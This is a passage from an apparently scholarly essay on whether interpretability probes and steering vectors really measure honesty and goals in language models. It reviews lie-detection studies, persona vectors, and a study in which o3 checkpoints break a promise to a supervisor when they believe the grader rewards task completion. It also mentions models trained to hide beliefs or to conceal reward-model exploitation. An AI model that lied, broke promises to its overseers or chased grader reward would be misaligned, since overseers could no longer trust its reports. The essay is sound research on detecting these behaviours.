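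They also found an example in which a user asked Gemma 3 a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The answer was false on purpose, but Gemma can hardly have been trying to fool the user.

Ren and colleagues check a model's belief by asking about it several times without pressure, and discard cases where the answers conflict. When they later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This agreement is useful evidence for the labels, but a model that treated the exchange as role-play might also agree that its statements were false.

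Cooney and colleagues tried to build clearer cases. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman chose feminine word endings when it translated the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French. The best version used the hidden belief in 78% of such tasks.

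| Detector | Accuracy on prompted lies | Accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These figures are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the detector classifies correctly. Chance is 0.5. Part of the drop comes from the threshold, since the first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them.

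In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared lies and honest replies that had identical wording. The lies came from a part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by four open models, in which the models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these, their directions based on deceptive and honest personas did no better in Llama than random directions.

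They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They gave each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The questions still differed, which could explain part of the separation.

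It makes sense that a knowledge direction would work here. Let b be +1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it rejects it, and let s be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model is honest when b × s = 1. No weighted sum of b and s can separate the honest pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the dishonest pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe can therefore detect honesty in general only if the network has already computed whether the statement matches the belief, or if the activations contain some other sign of lying. But when every reply is a denial, s is fixed, so b alone determines whether the reply is honest. A direction that detects false denials may therefore measure knowledge, and it could fail on other kinds of lies.

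Lie detection is still poor in practice. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each set. None of the detectors caught half of the lies in any model.

### Steering can change more than honesty

A direction can also respond to only one concept yet change others when a researcher steers with it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of two small models. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, although each concept was spread over about ten features. They then increased the feature most strongly correlated with each concept and measured the effects with probes at the last layer.

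Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in all the others. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. That total is spread over many alternatives, however. With a score of 0.5 and eight other concept values, each of those would change about a quarter as much as the target on average. The researchers also set features to five times their highest normal activation, which may have caused some of the side effects.

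Steering with two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features hardly interfered with each other. Yet each feature alone affected several concepts. An honesty vector that doesn't interact with a politeness vector may therefore still change more than honesty.

Studies of honesty steering have usually measured too few outcomes to show whether the steering changed honesty or something else. In *Representation Engineering*, adding an honesty vector raised a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 35.9% to 42.4%. The researchers attributed the gain to greater honesty, but the test checks whether answers are correct, so better recall would also raise the score. Ren and colleagues adapted a related method and raised the same model's honesty score by 13.1 percentage points on their own test. That test separates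 honesty from accuracy, but it doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a vector that made the model more evasive would also improve the score. Reporting accuracy, evasion and politeness alongside honesty would show how much of the change was intended.

### Stating the predictions in advance

Most of these alternative explanations came up only after a probe had failed. Confirmatory factor analysis, a method psychologists use, requires researchers to specify their model earlier. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers estimate every loading and then look for a convenient rotation. In the confirmatory version, they first state which factors affect which measures and fix the other loadings at zero, so the model can fail to fit the data.

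The invented matrix comes from such a model, in which each score is

x = t × trait + m × method + ε.

Probes have a trait loading of 0.7 and a method loading of 0.5, self-reports have 0.6 and 0.5, and behaviour has 0.8 and 0.3. Honesty correlates at 0.3 with accuracy and 0.1 with politeness, and the methods don't correlate. The honesty probe and honest behaviour share only a trait, so they correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The honesty and accuracy probes share a method and have correlated traits, so they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. A model of this form has 18 loadings and 3 correlations between traits. These 21 numbers have to reproduce all 36 correlations between different measures, so the model can easily fail to fit. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a questionnaire that yields five factors when people answer it and three or seven when language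 models do.

Someone with a single direction can adopt the habit without the full statistical model, by writing down predictions like these before testing it.

| Comparison | If the direction measures honesty |
|---|---|
| The same denial, with and without knowledge of the answer | Lower score with knowledge |
| A correct answer and an honest mistake | No difference |
| A blunt and a polite version of the same honest answer | No difference |
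| An honest answer that follows a formatting rule and one that breaks it | No difference |
| A true statement chosen to mislead and one chosen to inform | Lower score for the first, if honesty includes intent |

The researcher should also say how large a difference would count as failure, because a test with few examples will often find no difference. Al Zami and colleagues did some of this by writing down 11 criteria before they evaluated a second version of their knowledge direction, built from new questions. The second version met all of them.

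### Does honesty cause the score?

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued in 2004 that correlations are the wrong kind of evidence for validity. In Lin's summary, they require that the attribute exist in whatever is being tested and that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. The length of someone's left foot closely predicts the length of the right one and correlates with all the same things, but it does not measure the right foot. An injury that changed the length of only one foot would make this clear.

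Freiesleben replies that the first condition is too demanding for abilities like reasoning in language models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms mainly for much narrower ones. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network of relations, which is easier to test in language models than in people, since one model can take any number of tests. His position is reasonable for benchmarks, but a monitor for lies needs the causal link, because a model might start lying in a new situation where the usual correlates of lying are missing.

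Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that honesty affects the score along that direction, which is Borsboom's condition for the score to measure honesty. Adding a vector v to an activation raises the score along v by simple arithmetic, whatever v represents.

Klein's experiments test the right causal link, from concept to score, but for a simpler concept than honesty. When someone rewrote a restaurant review to change the opinion of the service, the score of every leading "service" probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between positive and negative reviews. But changing only the opinion of the food moved some of these scores by as much as 0.89 times the gap. A score of T + αN, which mixes the target concept T with something else, N, still satisfies both of Borsboom's conditions, because T is real and changes the score. Discriminant tests are therefore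 needed alongside the causal test, to check whether other concepts also change the score.

A researcher could write questions about invented facts, which no model could already know, and teach the answers to one copy of a model. That copy and an untaught copy would then receive the same question, followed by the same reply denying knowledge of the answer. The denial would be false only for the copy that had learned the answer. Another copy, trained on answers to different questions, would show how much the training itself changed the score on the honesty direction. If the score fell only where the model knew the answer, its knowledge must have caused the fall, because the question and reply were identical. To test whether the direction measures honesty or only knowledge, the researcher could repeat the experiment with a reply that states the correct answer. If the direction measures honesty,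 learning the answer should not lower the score for that reply.

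## Goals and the difference between a state and a trait

A model that lies in one conversation may be pursuing a goal that it will still have in the next, or it may only be responding to that prompt. Psychologists distinguish states, which are temporary conditions such as nervousness before an exam, from traits, which are lasting tendencies such as being an anxious person. Claims about a model's goals are usually about traits, but activations show the model's state while it processes a particular input.

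### Between people and within one person

*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) uses typing to show how a pattern across people can reverse within each person. Someone who has to type faster makes more mistakes, but fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are better at typing. Here are invented figures for three typists, with three sessions each.

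| Typist | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 25, 40, 55 | 94%, 92%, 90% |
| Ben | 55, 70, 85 | 96%, 94%, 92% |
| Cora | 85, 100, 115 | 98%, 96%, 94% |

The three typists' average speeds and average accuracies correlate at +1, while each typist's own speeds and accuracies correlate at −1. The covariance over all nine sessions is the sum of the two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the averages + average covariance within a person = 40 − 20 = 20.

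That gives a correlation of 0.32, which matches neither the correlation between people's averages nor the correlation within any one person's sessions. A factor fitted to the averages would raise both speed and accuracy, so we might call it skill, while we might use the name haste for a factor fitted to Ann's sessions, since it would raise her speed and lower her accuracy.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar described when the two kinds of analysis must agree. Each person's scores have to be stationary, meaning that their averages and correlations don't change over time, and the same model has to govern everyone. He called this condition ergodicity, a term from physics, and thought that psychological data rarely meet it. In simulations by Molenaar and his colleagues, different people's scores followed different factor models, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the whole group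 very well.

Correlations across people and within individuals also differ in real data. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (2023) describes a study in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people. Within individuals, the correlations varied much more, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

This limits what a factor can explain. In 2003 Borsboom and two colleagues argued that differences in a latent variable can cause differences between people's test scores, even if the variable causes nothing inside any one person. For example, Ann may solve a number puzzle by remembering a similar one and trying out a rule. A full account of how she solved it need not include a step called "general intelligence", even if that factor describes how she differs from Ben. Weinberger objected in 2015 that any latent cause must act within people. In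 *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind using latent variable models.

We can still learn about individuals from evidence about groups, but we need a theory of how the differences between people arise. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people.

### What varies when only the prompt changes

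A direction computed from many prompts to one model describes how that model's state varies from prompt to prompt. The data resemble Ann's sessions more than a comparison of Ann with Ben. For example, the Assistant Axis describes differences between the roles one model can play.

These methods can even miss a goal because it is always present. Suppose the activation for prompt i is

hᵢ = c + sᵢ,

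where c is a goal's contribution, the same for every prompt, and sᵢ is everything else. A difference of means gives

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (c + s̄⁺) − (c + s̄⁻) = s̄⁺ − s̄⁻,

so c cancels. PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, and an SAE can absorb it into its constant offset. To find c, a researcher has to compare the model with one that lacks the goal, such as an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training).

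A lasting goal could also affect the activations only when the model has an opportunity to pursue it. A direction computed across prompts could then capture the goal, but the researcher would still have to show that the same state returns whenever the opportunity arises.

Conversely, a correlation across models may not hold within a single model. Ren and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be less honest, but this doesn't mean that a given model is less honest about the subjects it knows best.

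### Are people consistent enough to have traits?

The American psychologist Walter Mischel challenged the idea of broad traits in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He reviewed studies of behaviour and found little consistency from one situation to another. According to the encyclopedia entry *Person-Situation Debate*, his conclusions became the basis of situationism, the view that situations strongly determine what people do.

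Mischel (2004) later described the assumption he had attacked, which was that people keep roughly the same rank on a trait in every situation. Researchers had assumed this since a 1928 study of conscientiousness in schoolchildren, so they expected the most conscientious child in class to be among the most conscientious at home.

Defenders of traits, such as Seymour Epstein, replied that single actions are noisy and that averages are much more predictable. Suppose behaviour in any two situations correlates at r = 0.25. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over two separate sets of 20 situations correlate at

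20 × 0.25 / (1 + 19 × 0.25) = 0.87.

The average predicts someone's next action much less well. Its correlation with behaviour in one new situation is only 0.47, and averaging over more situations can never raise this above √0.25 = 0.5. Both sides were therefore partly right. For AI safety, the single action may matter more, because a model's average over thousands of tasks can be very reliable and still predict one dangerous decision poorly.

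Mischel came to look for consistency in how a person's behaviour varies with the situation. One child may hit back when other children tease him but obey adults, while another puts up with teasing but defies adults. The two could be equally aggressive on average and still differ in predictable ways. A model's goal could likewise be a stable rule linking what the model believes about a situation to what it does.

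### Four meanings of a goal direction

A direction that goes with goal-directed behaviour could encode at least four things.

| What it encodes | Example | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| The task in the prompt | Reach the marked square | A new instruction |
| The goal of a character | A villain's wish to deceive | A new character |
| A plan in progress | The word that will end a line of verse | Finishing or abandoning the plan |
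| A lasting disposition | Doing whatever the grader rewards | Further training |

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, text maps of grids and told it in the prompt to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

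The model also went after keys it didn't need. With the door removed, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction would be a small disposition competing with the task. But the prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have made keys seem important.

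The researchers looked for the goal inside the model by training probes to identify the contents of a square from an activation and the square's coordinates. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe that was a small neural network was right 76% of the time, and a linear probe was right 39% of the time. The neural network probe's top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even on the largest grids.

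Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but their linear probe was bound to do badly. Its score for "goal" has the form

w · h + ax + by + k,

where x and y are the coordinates and k is a constant. A change in the activation h therefore shifts the score equally on every square. For a given activation, this probe can't label one square "goal" and the squares on both sides of it "open", even if the network represents the goal's row and column linearly. A fairer test would use a linear probe to predict the row and column from h alone.

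The model's moves were the best available on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the decoded one, so some apparent failures may come from an imprecise representation of the grid. The 58% figure needs a control, because two of the four moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right.

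The causal evidence is weaker. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them at every layer for the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model another grid. Replacing them at a single layer, at the kind of position the probes read, had no effect, so the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use there.

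Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's upcoming moves from its activations. Their best decoder predicted the next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about the problem, up from 42% before. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, with 7.3% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because paths often continue in a straight line.

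*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a clearer example from Anthropic's model Claude. Asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, so Claude did have a plan, though it lasted for only one line.

Beckmann and Butlin also report a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks a model's preference for a task. For the ordinary assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" persona, the reading for phishing became high. The direction seems to encode the current character's preferences, and someone who saw only the assistant's readings could mistake them for fixed preferences of the model.

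Some of the best evidence that a direction can capture a lasting trait as well as a passing state comes from persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. In 2025 Chen and colleagues computed them by prompting a model to show a trait and then to suppress it. The same vectors predicted how the model's personality would shift after fine-tuning on narrow data. Insecure code is one example of such data, and training on it can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. So the directions along which one model varied between prompts were also directions along which its fine-tuned copies differed. Molenaar's argument shows that we can't assume this agreement, but there is evidence of it for these traits.

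### What does a persona vector belong to?

If a model can have goals, it is unclear what exactly has them. Beckmann and Butlin think three candidates are more promising than the model as a whole.

| Candidate | What counts as one mind | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything the weights can produce | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model running one conversation | Its character can change completely partway through |
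| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation with one persona | It begins with access to another mind's memories |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one persona in every conversation | Its instances share no memories and may hold contradictory beliefs |

Beckmann and Butlin's own small experiment shows how a persona can persist. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to claim that it was conscious. A model uses stored vectors from earlier tokens as it generates text. They shifted the stored vectors for the model's own past replies towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original vectors and a "language model" all ten times with the shifted ones.

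This is good evidence that the persona carries over within a conversation, which fits the virtual instance and the instance-persona. The model-persona has to be recognisable across conversations, and Beckmann and Butlin think this requires personas to occupy separate regions of activation space with natural boundaries. The evidence for such regions is thin. They note that conversational pressure was needed to move the model out of the assistant region, but its activations drifted away steadily, which would also happen if personas blended gradually into one another. A sudden jump, or a persona that persisted after the pressure stopped, would be better evidence.

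A goal direction may represent a preference that changes with the persona. Such a preference could belong to an instance-persona or a model-persona, but it is poor evidence that the model as a whole has that goal.

### Reward-seeking as a test case

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a disposition by behaviour, without using a direction. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

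To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents mention the leadership because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that its developers wanted the same thing.

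They then asked each copy to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and gave it a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The models came from an early and a late stage of training for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise. The last column shows the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), between the two conditions.

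| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened those gaps too.

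To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The method identified the right authority for the first two models. For the third, it wrongly put the grader slightly ahead of users on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

Reward-seeking in this sense is the kind of trait Mischel came to accept. A model that breaks its promise under one belief and keeps it under the other consistently follows the grader, even though its honesty varies. Højmark and colleagues limit the claim to the kinds of task they tested. The rise was clear on some of these and uncertain on others, and it comes from a single training run. They also didn't check broadly whether the fine-tuning had changed the models in other ways.

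### The test for a goal claim

A researcher who claims that a direction encodes a lasting goal should be able to use it to predict what the model will do in new situations where the prompt's task, the current character and the supposed goal call for different actions. For instance, a "grader" direction found in coding tasks should help predict when a model will falsify a report in an office. Højmark and colleagues found that the late checkpoint's sensitivity to the grader extended to falsifying reports, so there is a real pattern to predict.

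Changing the direction should also change the model's pursuit of the goal while leaving its abilities intact. Suppose someone ablates a candidate direction in the two fine-tuned copies of the late checkpoint. The figures in the table are invented, except for the promise-breaking rates in the first row, which were measured.

| Result of ablation | Breaks promise, grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Solves ordinary tasks | Recalls what the grader rewards |
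|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 87% | 9% | 80% | 95% |
| Removes the goal | 45% | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Removes knowledge about the grader | 45% | 43% | 79% | 30% |
| Damages the model | 45% | 43% | 35% | 60% |

The gap in promise-breaking closes in all three cases, but only the second row supports the goal claim. Steering results from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite, show why the extra columns matter. Steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The reward could have fallen because the model cared less about it or because the model had become worse at the tasks.

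Researchers could first try the test on a model whose goal they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit biases in the reward models that score AI responses, and to hide that it does so. Researchers could prompt the original model to pursue this objective and compute a direction from the change in its activations. They could then compute a second direction by giving the original and trained models the same ordinary text and averaging the difference between their activations. If the two directions matched, and ablating the shared direction stopped the trained model from exploiting the biases without making it less capable, that would be good evidence that the direction encodes a standing goal.
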